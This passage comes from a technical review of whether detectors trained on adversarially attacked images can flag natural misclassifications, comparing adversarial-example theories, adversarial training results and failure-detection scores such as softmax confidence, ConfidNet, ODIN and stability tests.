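The clean errors before and after rejection give an estimate of how many in-domain mistakes can be detected from each classifier's confidence. The normally trained classifier misclassified 8.3% of the test images, and its error after rejection implies that about 7.3% of the test images were both misclassified and accepted. Rejection by confidence therefore removed roughly one mistake in eight. For the confidence-calibrated classifier, the same calculation gives 10.1% before rejection and 6.4% after, so rejection removed more than one mistake in three at the same rate of false alarms.

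The practical benefit is smaller than this suggests, because the new training also caused additional mistakes. Out of every 1,000 test images, the confidence-calibrated classifier accepted about 64 wrong answers and 890 right ones, while the normal classifier accepted 73 wrong and 908 right. A slightly stricter threshold might have given the normal classifier the same results. The additional answers it rejected would have to include about one wrong answer for every two right ones, which is plausible among its least confident answers.

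These experiments are several years old. Arunan J's 2026 detector, whose results on natural mistakes varied widely between runs, finished training on a mixture of 50% natural, 30% attacked and 20% shifted or noisy images. Arunan J removed each type of feature from the detector in turn but never removed the attacked images from the training set, so their contribution is unknown. The natural mistakes for both training and testing came from the CIFAR-10 validation set, and Arunan J describes no split between them. If some images appeared in both, the detector could have memorised them.

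### From simulated attacks to real particle collisions

Physicists have recently trained a detector on attacks and run it on real measurements. They train classifiers on simulated particle collisions and then apply them to real ones, so they need to know whether the simulation differs from reality in ways that mislead the classifier. *Shapes are not enough* (Bechtle, Flek and colleagues, 2026) introduces CONSERVAttack, an attack that imitates such hidden differences. It changes the numbers describing each simulated collision so that the classifier errs, but keeps the distribution of every number and the correlations between them almost unchanged across the whole set of collisions. The usual checks of a simulation would therefore miss the changes.

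One classifier from Bechtle and colleagues uses 87 numbers per collision to separate collisions that produce two top quarks from those that produce two W bosons. The attack changed the classification of 67.5% of the collisions on average. The researchers then trained a second network to tell clean simulated collisions from attacked ones and ran it on real collisions that the CMS experiment at CERN had recorded in 2012. Even at strict thresholds, the network classified about 80% of the real collisions as clean, almost the same share as for clean simulated ones, although its results on real collisions varied more between training runs.

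Moving from simulated to real data did not make the network flag everything, which is reassuring about false alarms. However, the result does not show whether the network detects natural mistakes, because Bechtle and colleagues labelled every real collision "clean" and nobody knows the true class of an individual real collision. The roughly 20% that the network flagged may include many that the classifier gets wrong, or no more than a random sample of the same size would.

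Another of their results may be more relevant. They trained the detector ten times and counted how often it mistakenly flagged each clean simulated collision. More collisions were flagged in two, three or four of the ten runs than chance would explain, so some unaltered collisions consistently resemble attacked ones. The true class of a simulated collision is known, so Bechtle and colleagues could check whether the classifier misclassifies these collisions more often than others. This would directly test transfer to natural mistakes.

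They did find that training on attacked collisions can improve a classifier's performance on unaltered ones when data are scarce. For a different task, recognising collisions that produce a Higgs boson, they cut the training set from about 150,000 collisions to 5,000 and added attacked versions. The classifier's AUROC on unaltered test collisions rose by about one percentage point on average over ten runs. They did not compare this with adding randomly perturbed copies, so the gain may come from more varied training data rather than from the attack.

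## Why artificial and natural mistakes might be alike or different

A detector trained on attacked images can recognise natural failures only if the two kinds of mistake have something in common. The transfer experiments do not settle whether they do, because differences in image source or training data could explain many of the results. Research into why adversarial examples exist provides separate evidence, some linking adversarial mistakes to ordinary ones and some suggesting that attacks move images outside the distribution of natural images.

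### Errors in noise and errors nearby

One reason to think artificial and natural mistakes are alike comes from work on random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that if a classifier sometimes misclassifies noisy copies of an image, we should expect adversarial examples very close to the original.

Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at a distance d. Someone adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and in any single direction that part has standard deviation σ, however many pixel values there are. The share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong is then μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for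 the distance gives

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so the boundary is 0.23 away. The noise has a typical length of σ√n, or about 39 for the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, so the nearest mistake is about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Changing every pixel value by one 8-bit step (1/255) moves the image by 1.5, so an attack limited to that step size could easily reach the nearest mistake if the classifier's weights are spread over many pixels.

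Deep networks roughly follow this formula. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, and used PGD to search for the nearest mistake. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance PGD found was close to the formula's prediction. In one example, an ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to that mistake, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack free to choose any class found a different mistake at only 0.024. A digit classifier trained to resist attacks did not follow the formula, because it withstood small perturbations but did no better in noise.

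A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, applies to a region of mistakes of any shape, not just one with a flat boundary. If a share μ of the noisy copies (below one half) falls inside the region, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of it. This limits the region's distance from a typical noisy copy, but not from the clean original.

When Ford and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices of image space, a mistake found with noise and one found with PGD lay in the same connected region. This is good evidence that errors caused by noise are like adversarial ones. But an image that can be attacked successfully may still be classified correctly under noise. If an image is 1.5 away from the decision boundary, a one-step attack can just reach the boundary when the weights are all of equal size. Noise with σ = 0.1 would have to be 15 standard deviations from its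 mean to cross it, so it practically never would. Many mistakes in a detector's training set may therefore come from images that noise would leave correctly classified.

We can also infer little about ordinary photographs from the formula. Two photographs of cats differ in pose, lighting and background rather than by independent noise in every pixel. A 3% error rate on test photographs does not determine how far any one of them is from the boundary.

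In a measurement closer to everyday conditions, Ford and colleagues tested an Inception v3 that they had trained on noisy images. It was 57% accurate on heavily noisy pictures, but only 10% accurate on a published version of the same test, stored as compressed JPEG files. People could hardly see the difference between the two versions, and nobody had designed the compression to fool the network. Subtle changes can therefore cause many mistakes without an attacker, at least in pictures that are already badly degraded.

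### Useful patterns or flaws of one network

The noise argument does not explain what the classifier responds to when a tiny perturbation changes its answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that it responds to patterns that predict the class but that people cannot see. With two classes, coded y = 1 and y = −1, the paper calls a pattern f useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, meaning it tends to agree with the true class. The pattern is also robust if that average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. A useful pattern that is not robust is called "non-robust". Ordinary training still rewards a classifier for using non-robust patterns because they improve accuracy.

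To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that look mislabelled. They perturbed each image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to a chosen target class, then labelled it as that class. For instance, a picture of a cat would be labelled "deer" and contain a faint pattern that leads the classifier to predict deer. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

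| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target class fixed for each true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence that the network learned from the perturbations. If every cat is labeled "deer", a network that learns from the visible content will call cats deer, which is wrong on the test images. The network still reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, so it must have learned from the perturbations. The random version is weaker evidence because the perturbations may contain faint traces of visible features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) estimates that such traces can explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in that version.

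The same idea would explain why an attack on one classifier often fools another, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled pictures. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the original perturbations.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that adversarial examples can also exist without such patterns. The attack looks for a change that makes one network f answer with the target class t while ten other networks f₁ to f₁₀ keep giving the true class y. It minimises

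L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where L is the loss. The table compares it with PGD on CIFAR-10, with a bound of 8/255. In the last two columns, a new network has trained on the perturbed pictures, each labelled with the next class in the list.

| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a newly trained network | New network gives the true class | New network gives the next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
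| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fool the network they target almost every time, but a new network trained on the perturbed images learns nothing about the true classes from the perturbations. It learns from the visible content instead, and calls most cats "deer" because cats were labeled "deer" in its training data.

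Nakkiran also showed how such a flaw can arise. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight random noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can solve it and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, misclassified almost every test image after changes of 0.01. It had still been robust after a single pass through the data, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

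In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that both kinds of adversarial example exist, and said they had never claimed that useful patterns were the only cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points to superposition as a cause, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so it cannot keep them fully apart.

The two views lead to different expectations for a failure detector. If an attack adds useful patterns, an attacked image of a cat contains both the visible shape of a cat and the faint pattern of a deer, which are conflicting evidence. An unaltered photograph might contain the same conflict by chance, for instance because the cat's fur has an unusual texture. A detector trained to recognize the conflict would catch both kinds of mistake. It should also keep working when the base classifier changes, because the new classifier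 would rely on many of the same patterns.

If the attack exploits a flaw in one network, a detector that sees only the image has to learn which images trigger that network's flaws. This knowledge would be of little use with another classifier, and would help detect natural failures only where an unaltered image triggers the same flaw.

Han and Zhang's detectors kept most of their accuracy when the classifier changed, which fits the useful-pattern view better. Han and Zhang also used ordinary attacks such as PGD, which carried useful patterns in Nakkiran's experiment. But a detector of hard images would transfer just as well without using any pattern in the perturbation.

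A more direct test would be to train one detector on PGD images and another on images from Nakkiran's attack, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and compare them on unaltered photographs. If the training works because of useful patterns, the PGD detector should be clearly better. The experiment would need a bound smaller than 8/255, because large perturbations make poor training images, and it is uncertain how often Nakkiran's attack would succeed within that bound.

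### Attacks that leave the set of natural images

The main argument that artificial and natural mistakes differ is geometric. Most possible arrangements of pixel values look like static. The ones that a camera or a pen could produce form a much smaller set, which researchers call the data manifold. Changing a few meaningful quantities, such as the angle or thickness of a letter, gives other images in this set. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) used this idea in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* to separate two kinds of attack.

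A regular attack adds a change δ directly to the pixels, within a bound ε, until the classifier f gives a wrong answer. An on-manifold attack changes the meaningful quantities instead. If z is the list of quantities that describes an image and dec is the program that draws an image from such a list, the attack searches for a small change ζ that makes

f(dec(z + ζ)) ≠ y.

The true class y must also remain the most probable class for the new image. Otherwise, an attack could turn a "5" into a real "6", and the classifier's correct answer of "6" would count as a mistake.

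The definitions are easiest to apply when the drawing program is known exactly, so Stutz and colleagues generated pictures of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifted, stretched, sheared and rotated them at random. For each regular adversarial example, they searched for the closest picture the program could draw. This was almost always the original picture, which means the perturbation had moved it almost straight off the manifold. They found the same for handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

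Stutz and colleagues then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the number of images grew, the classifiers made fewer mistakes on new letters and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but regular attacks succeeded about as often as before. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the kind a classifier makes on new images from the same source, whereas regular ones are a separate problem. The relationship was less clear for pictures of clothing, where they used a learned image generator that did not reproduce the real images closely.

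Their regular attacks had a bound of 0.3, or about 77 brightness steps, but perturbations don't have to be that large to leave the manifold. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found the same effect with much smaller ones. Their classifier had to decide whether a drawn curve crosses itself. A program generated the curves and worked out the correct answers, so they could estimate how far each image was from the true boundary, where the correct answer changes and not just the classifier's answer.

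After training on 66 million curves, the classifier was 98.75% accurate. Of its mistakes, 53% were very close to the true boundary, compared with 6% of all curves. In many of them the crossing was hard to see. The most effective on-manifold attack lowered accuracy only to 94.8%. A regular attack lowered it to 12.86% while changing each pixel by less than one 8-bit step on average, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The regular attack worked on both easy and difficult curves, so the resulting mistakes were no closer to the true boundary than ordinary images.

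A successful attack shows that an image was near the classifier's decision boundary, but the picture may still be clear. Natural mistakes, at least in this experiment, were often on pictures that are hard to judge. This difference is a serious objection to training detectors on attacked images.

The objection is weaker when most attacks fail. Kindermans and Staats trained another classifier on curves with random noise, and it was still 92.84% accurate under the same regular attack. The few attacks that succeeded were mostly on difficult curves, about as close to the true boundary as natural mistakes. Han and Zhang's PGD attacks on ImageNet, with a bound of 1/255, also mostly failed, overturning only about one in six of the ResNet50's correct answers. Their detector learned from both the successes and the failures, so it could learn which pictures are vulnerable, and these may well be the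 ones that are difficult for the classifier anyway.

It is unclear whether weak attacks on photographs succeed mainly on difficult pictures, because nobody can calculate the true boundary between cats and dogs. Researchers could ask several people to label the pictures and check whether the labelers disagree more often about those that a one-step attack causes the classifier to mislabel. If they do not, the parallel with the curves does not hold.

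### Does curing artificial mistakes cure natural ones?

If the two kinds of mistake share a cause, a classifier that learns to avoid one kind should also make fewer of the other. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images with their correct labels, is one way to test this. Results on corrupted images are mixed. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's average accuracy over a set of corruptions, with clear gains on noise and blur. But it lowered accuracy on fog and on the most severe loss of contrast, where accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3%. A possible reason is that fog and low contrast both shrink the differences between pixels, so a classifier that has learned to ignore small differences may ignore what is left of the object.

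*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that regular adversarial training could make ImageNet classifiers much worse on corrupted images, again especially with fog and low contrast. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) traced part of the disagreement to the size of the perturbations used in training. With a well-chosen size, adversarial training improved accuracy on corrupted images from CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet. It also improved calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. Calibration matters more than accuracy for detecting failures.

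Comparisons like these can be unfair if the attacks are much stronger than the corruptions. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) used five image collections and adjusted the attacks and corruptions so that each lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy by ten percentage points. Training on attacked images lowered accuracy on naturally perturbed ones. Training on images with wavy distortions, elastic distortions or a covered area improved accuracy on both natural and adversarial perturbations. Han and Zhang found the reverse for detectors, with attacked images on average the better training material.

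Corruptions are still artificial changes to existing pictures. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers on unmodified photographs from new sources. A classifier that is better on ImageNet is usually better on these as well, so they measured what they call effective robustness:

ρ = (accuracy on the new photographs) − (accuracy expected from the ImageNet score).

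A classifier's ρ is its accuracy on the new photographs minus the accuracy expected from its ImageNet score. The expected accuracy was estimated from classifiers with no special protection. If such classifiers with a given ImageNet score usually get 63% of the new photographs right and another classifier with that score gets 66%, its ρ is 3 points.

On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, robustness to attacks had almost no correlation with ρ (−0.05), while robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24. Some of the attacks were bounded by 0.5/255 and 2/255, so the result applies to perturbations of about the size that Han and Zhang used.

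Adversarial training did seem to help with two other shifts. The first was between neighbouring video frames, which look alike to people but often get different answers from a classifier. Adversarially trained classifiers had an average ρ of 6.7 points on one collection of such frames and 4.9 on another. For ResNet50s, however, accuracy was 8.5 and 0.7 points lower than without adversarial training, because the networks had become worse overall. The gain was clearest on ImageNet-R, which shows objects in forms such as paintings and sculptures. One adversarially trained network with an added denoising step had a ρ of 22.7 points there and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Only training on larger and more varied collections helped with several natural shifts, and even that did not always work.

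Adversarial training can make classifiers more sensitive to unusual backgrounds in photographs. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ordinary ones. One test measured how much accuracy fell when an object's background came from a random class instead of its own. The relative drop was 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet50 and 18.9% for one trained against large L2 perturbations. The drop was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten networks trained against L2 attacks, but in only five of the ten trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value.

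Moayeri and colleagues explain the difference by what each bound lets an attacker change. An L2 bound limits the total change to the image. If a classifier looks only at the bird, the attacker can put all of that change into the bird, so the classifier is safer if it also uses the background. A per-pixel bound lets the attacker change both the bird and the background by the full amount at once, so the background offers protection only if changing its meaning takes a larger perturbation.

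Newer work adds detail but doesn't settle the question for photographs. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) trained a classifier on synthetic data, used it to adversarially perturb the data, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. Perturbations with a limit on the change to each value made the second classifier rely less on a misleading feature that was moderately correlated with the class, but when the correlation was very strong, they did so only if the real feature was easier to learn than the misleading one.

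*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) tested large pretrained networks on three collections of corrupted images and two re-collected versions of CIFAR-10. Its sparse method lost a smaller share of accuracy than full adversarial training on three of the five. Because both methods are kinds of adversarial training, this result does not show how either compares with ordinary training. Outside vision, *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports that adversarial training helped with bird recordings.

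This is only indirect evidence about failure detectors, because accuracy and detectability can move in opposite directions. Suppose adversarial training raises a classifier's mistakes from 8 to 10 in every 100 images, but a detector catches 7 of the 10 where it used to catch 3 of the 8. The classifier is less accurate, but undetected mistakes have fallen from 5 to 3. The confidence-calibrated classifier described earlier showed a milder version of this effect. It made more mistakes in total, but a larger share of them could be detected from its confidence.

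Adversarial training also rewards a classifier for giving the same answer whether or not an attacker has changed the image, while detector training rewards distinguishing images that fool the classifier from images that do not. In detector training, the attacks target only the classifier, so the detector gains no protection by relying on backgrounds. Wang and colleagues' set-up is closer to detector training because their attacks also come from a fixed first network, but their second network still predicts the true class. A lack of benefit from adversarial training therefore weakens the case for a shared cause but does not rule out a useful detector.

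### Which natural errors lie near the boundary

Han and Zhang's boundary explanation fits borderline photographs best. If a classifier gives a blurred photograph of a cat 48% for "cat" and 52% for "dog", a slight change could decide the answer, as it does for many attacked training images. The explanation also fits mistakes caused by mild noise, as the flat-boundary formula predicts. It is less certain how many natural errors are of this kind. Even in the experiment with curves, where the classifier had almost unlimited training data, nearly half of the mistakes were not very close to the true boundary.

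The boundary explanation fits confident errors less well. When someone attacks an image that the classifier already gets confidently wrong, the answer usually stays wrong, so the attack adds no new mistake to the training set. The new mistakes come from images that the classifier gets right but that a small change can push into error. An image classified with high confidence may still be near the boundary, though, because PGD can produce confident mistakes with small changes. To test the explanation, developers would have to measure each error's distance from the boundary and compare detection rates for near and distant errors. If the explanation is right, training on attacks should improve detection mainly for errors near the boundary.

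The position of the decision boundary hardly matters for unseen objects, because a classifier that knows only cats and dogs is wrong about a horse on either side of it. The attacked training images all show familiar classes, so they contain no examples of this kind of mistake. A detector might still flag the horse if it had learned that images outside the data manifold are suspicious. But Han and Zhang trained only on attacked images, so being outside the manifold did not distinguish the classifier's wrong predictions from its right ones. The SAFE network learned to tell attacked images from clean ones, which makes it better suited to detecting unseen objects.

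Misleading backgrounds are perhaps the hardest case. In Waterbirds, one of the datasets Moayeri and colleagues used, most training pictures show land birds on land and waterbirds on water. A classifier can then mistake a land bird for a waterbird because there is a lake behind it, even though the picture is clear and contains nothing unfamiliar. A one-step perturbation may add a faint pattern associated with water, but it cannot add a lake. Attacking more pictures of land birds on land would therefore give the detector more mistakes, but none caused by a real water background. To learn to detect those, the detector would need pictures in which the bird and background don't match, which developers can make by cutting out birds and pasting them onto other scenes.

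## Other ways to detect the same failures

Developers who want to catch natural failures can use a score that needs no training, train a detector on natural mistakes, or test an image by making small changes to it. A detector trained on attacked images is worth building only if it does better than these alternatives.

### Scores that need no training

Softmax confidence is free, because the classifier computes it anyway, and it is hard to beat. Trust Score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses distances instead. It compares an image with the training images of each class, after discarding training images that lie in sparse regions, and calculates

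trust = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class).

Suppose the classifier answers "cat". If the image lies 2 units from the nearest cats and 6 from the nearest dogs, the score is 3. If it lies 4 units from the cats and 2 from the dogs, the score is 0.5 and the answer is suspect. But if the distances are computed from the classifier's own features, the score may miss a confident mistake, because the features that caused the final layer's error can also place the image close to the wrong class.

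Adding a distance to softmax confidence can make detection worse. *ShiftGuard* (2026) combined confidence, entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the classes) and a feature distance. In a single run, the AUROC for finding mistakes was 88.1% with the distance and 92.3% without it. Shao and colleagues' statistical model of features did about as well as calibrated softmax confidence on one CIFAR-100 network and worse on another.

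AUROC can mislead when a method also changes the classifier. If the new classifier makes extra mistakes that are easy to detect, the AUROC rises even though the system is worse. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of answers the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among those answers. AURC is the risk averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

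For example, suppose a classifier gets two of ten images wrong, and a detector ranks them as the most and fourth most suspicious. The system accepts the least suspicious images first. The first six answers are right, so the risk is 0. The seventh is wrong, which raises the risk to 1/7. Two right answers lower it to 1/8 and then 1/9, and the last mistake raises it to 2/10. The AURC is the average of these ten risks, 0.058. A perfect ranking would put both mistakes last and score 0.031, which is above zero because the classifier still makes mistakes. AURC therefore penalises both a poor classifier and a poor detector. The AURC figures below are multiplied by 1,000, so these two would be 58 and 31.

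Jaeger and colleagues used AURC to compare methods on six image collections. The tests covered unaltered images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes, and new classes. No newer method beat softmax confidence across the full range. Distance methods were most useful for new classes. With a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis distance did better than softmax confidence when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, with an AURC of 219 against 238. It did worse on unaltered CIFAR-100 images, with 21.4 against 14.2.

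*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) also found no advanced score that consistently beat softmax confidence on medical images. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested convolutional networks on four image collections and found an average AUROC of 87.6% for softmax confidence, 87.0% for entropy and 80.4% for the largest logit.

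Rounding probably makes softmax confidence look like a worse failure detector than it is in some published comparisons. Computers usually store numbers with 32 bits, which rounds a probability very close to 1 to exactly 1. Jaeger and colleagues found that this happened to about 82% of a vision transformer's answers on CIFAR-10. Those answers all tied for the highest confidence, and the AUROC was 85.9%. With 64-bit numbers it was 94.9%. A new detector with an AUROC of 90% would therefore outperform softmax confidence only if the comparison used 32-bit numbers.

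### Detectors trained on natural mistakes

Corbière and colleagues train ConfidNet to predict the probability that the classifier gives the true class, which separates right from wrong answers better than softmax confidence does. If a classifier wrongly answers "dog" with 90% confidence, the true class has a probability of at most 10%. A true-class probability above one half guarantees a right answer, and one below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, guarantees a wrong one. This probability also varies among right answers, so even a detector with few mistakes to learn from can learn which right answers were nearly wrong. However, it is difficult to estimate because ConfidNet doesn't know the true class.

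In Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, ConfidNet had a lower AURC than softmax confidence in 10 of 23 tests with convolutional networks and tied in one. The table shows some of the results. In the "dropout" column, the score is the softmax confidence averaged over 50 predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off.

| Images | Softmax confidence | Softmax with dropout | ConfidNet |
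|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-100, unaltered | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 269 | 290 |
| Wildlife cameras | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 |
| Tissue slides | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 |

On the unaltered CIFAR images, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than softmax confidence with dropout. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, so fewer mistakes went undetected with dropout than with ConfidNet. ConfidNet's clearest success was on tissue slides, where results varied a lot between runs, and its clearest failure was on wildlife photographs.

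Steep slope loss is designed to keep detectors from calling almost every answer "right" when mistakes are scarce. It replaces the usual logistic loss with two steep curves that face opposite ways, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. Training therefore pushes outputs near the dividing line strongly towards the correct side. This makes better use of the available mistakes but does not supply new ones.

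Holding back some training images from the classifier supplies new mistakes for a detector to learn from. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes a small network trained on a held-out fifth of the training images to predict a ResNet-18's loss. On CIFAR-100 and on StanfordCars, a collection of car photographs, the predicted loss ranked mistakes better than softmax confidence did.

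Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, tried to correct mistakes as well as detect them. Their detector is a set of decision trees that takes the classifier's probabilities as input. When it flags an answer, a second set of trees predicts whether the mistake is severe, such as putting a cat in the dog group or a malignant lesion in the benign group. If so, the system switches to the most probable class in the other group.

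The tree-based detector was trained on the classifier's answers to its own training images, where mistakes are usually scarce and unrepresentative. In the test on cats and dogs, it was compared with a rule that flagged every answer with below-average softmax confidence. Of the answers the detector flagged, 62% were wrong, compared with 51% for the rule. But the published scores imply that the detector caught only about 28% of the mistakes, while the rule caught about 76%. A stricter confidence threshold would also have flagged fewer right answers, so the comparison does not show that the detector ranks mistakes better than softmax confidence does.

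The corrections reduced severe mistakes by 7.7% for cats and dogs, 12.6% for prostate tissue and 34.1% for skin lesions. The reduction for skin lesions came entirely from benign lesions classified as malignant, which fell from 153 to 75. The number of malignant lesions classified as benign, usually the more dangerous mistake, rose from 67 to 70.

### Small changes as a test

Developers can also change each new image slightly and watch how the classifier's output responds. ODIN, the method introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, does this with a reversed attack. It moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence in its current answer:

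x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x)).

Here S(x) is the softmax confidence. The nudge tends to raise confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, so the confidence on the nudged image separates the two groups better.

ODIN also divides the logits by a temperature T, often as high as 1,000, before it applies the softmax function. At such a high temperature,

S ≈ (1/K) · (1 + (largest logit − average logit)/T).

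The score then depends on how far the largest logit exceeds the average of all the logits, rather than mainly on its lead over the next-largest ones. On a CIFAR-10 network, ODIN cut the share of unfamiliar images (small ImageNet pictures) wrongly accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images.

ODIN helps much less with mistakes on familiar images. *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) compared it with softmax confidence, using the same small input perturbation for both methods so that only the temperature differed. ODIN raised the AUROC from 89.8% to 91.3% for one CIFAR-10 network and from 92.4% to 92.6% for another. On ImageNet, the two methods scored the same.

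A flipped photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so a reliable prediction should stay the same. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, measured the KL divergence between the classifier's probabilities for an image and for its mirror image. They also trained a small network on the classifier's logits for the original image and five altered versions, including a flip, a blur and a change of contrast, using natural mistakes on images the classifier had not seen. The table gives the AUROC for natural mistakes.

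| Images | Softmax confidence | Divergence | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (ten classes) | 80.6% | 81.4% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.4% | 83.5% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet | 84.2% | 85.2% | 87.5% |

The divergence barely improved on softmax confidence, while the trained network gained three to four points. On ImageNet, the network learned from a fifth of the validation images. The classifier was 81% accurate, so it made about 1,900 mistakes on them. Training a useful detector of natural mistakes therefore does not always require attacks.

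The divergence was much better at detecting attacks than natural mistakes. When Bahat and colleagues counted an ImageNet answer as wrong only if the true class was missing from the classifier's top five, the AUROC was 96.6% for Carlini-Wagner images and 82.3% for natural mistakes. A flip probably disrupts a perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions, but the cause of a natural mistake, such as a misleading background, remains in the mirror image. This difference is a reason to doubt that a detector trained on one kind of mistake will recognise the other.

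Kalita and Singh explain why stability adds so little on unaltered images. Let γ be the lead of the classifier's largest logit over the second largest, and let Δ be the list of changes in the logits when the image changes. For the answer to change, a rival has to make up the whole lead. The smallest change that achieves this raises the rival's logit by γ/2 and lowers the current answer's logit by γ/2. An answer can therefore change only if

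γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖.

With a lead of 2, for example, the logits must move by at least 1.41 to change the answer. Answers with a small lead change easily, but the classifier's output already contains the lead. A stability test adds information only if, at the same lead, the logits move further for wrong answers than for right ones. When Kalita and Singh compared images with similar leads, the size of the movement separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 51.5%.

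They tested stability under slight rotation, noise, blur, compression and changes in brightness and contrast. For ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, their stability score had an AUROC of 90.4% on natural mistakes, compared with 92.0% for softmax confidence. Under PGD with a bound of 2/255, it separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 82.9%, compared with 37.0% for softmax confidence. Bahat and colleagues found the same pattern.

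Stability also helped with noisy pictures. Checking whether the answer stayed the same after blurring each picture gave an AUROC of 87.8%, compared with 75.3% for the lead alone. A model that combined stability with confidence gained 6.7 points on noise when it had trained on other types of noise, but only 0.2 points when it had trained on other families of corruption, such as blur and weather. Like detectors trained on attacks, detectors that use stability can work well on the kind of failure they trained on and poorly on another.

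Averaging the predictions for several versions of an image worked better than measuring their disagreement. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, average confidence over flipped and shifted copies had an AUROC of 93.9%, almost two points above softmax confidence. Averaging brought no gain in another group of 13 networks. The network trained by Bahat and colleagues could have learned a similar average, so its advantage may not come from detecting instability.

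### Distance to the decision boundary

Yan and Weng use an attack to measure how far an image lies from the decision boundary, and treat the classifier's answer as doubtful when that distance is small. Their score, the robust radius, is the smallest ε for which changing each pixel value by at most ε can alter the answer. A detector that uses the radius requires only that natural mistakes lie closer to the boundary than correct answers do. Adversarial mistakes need not resemble natural ones, because the detector never trains on attacked images as examples of failure.

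In their measurements on a ResNet18, the median radius was 0.00089 for right answers and 0.00017 for wrong ones. This supports part of Han and Zhang's boundary explanation, because a typical natural mistake was about a fifth as far from the boundary as a typical right answer. But the two groups overlapped, and the radius separated them with an AUROC of only 82.9%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, both medians are less than a quarter of one 8-bit step, so even a typical right answer was fragile.

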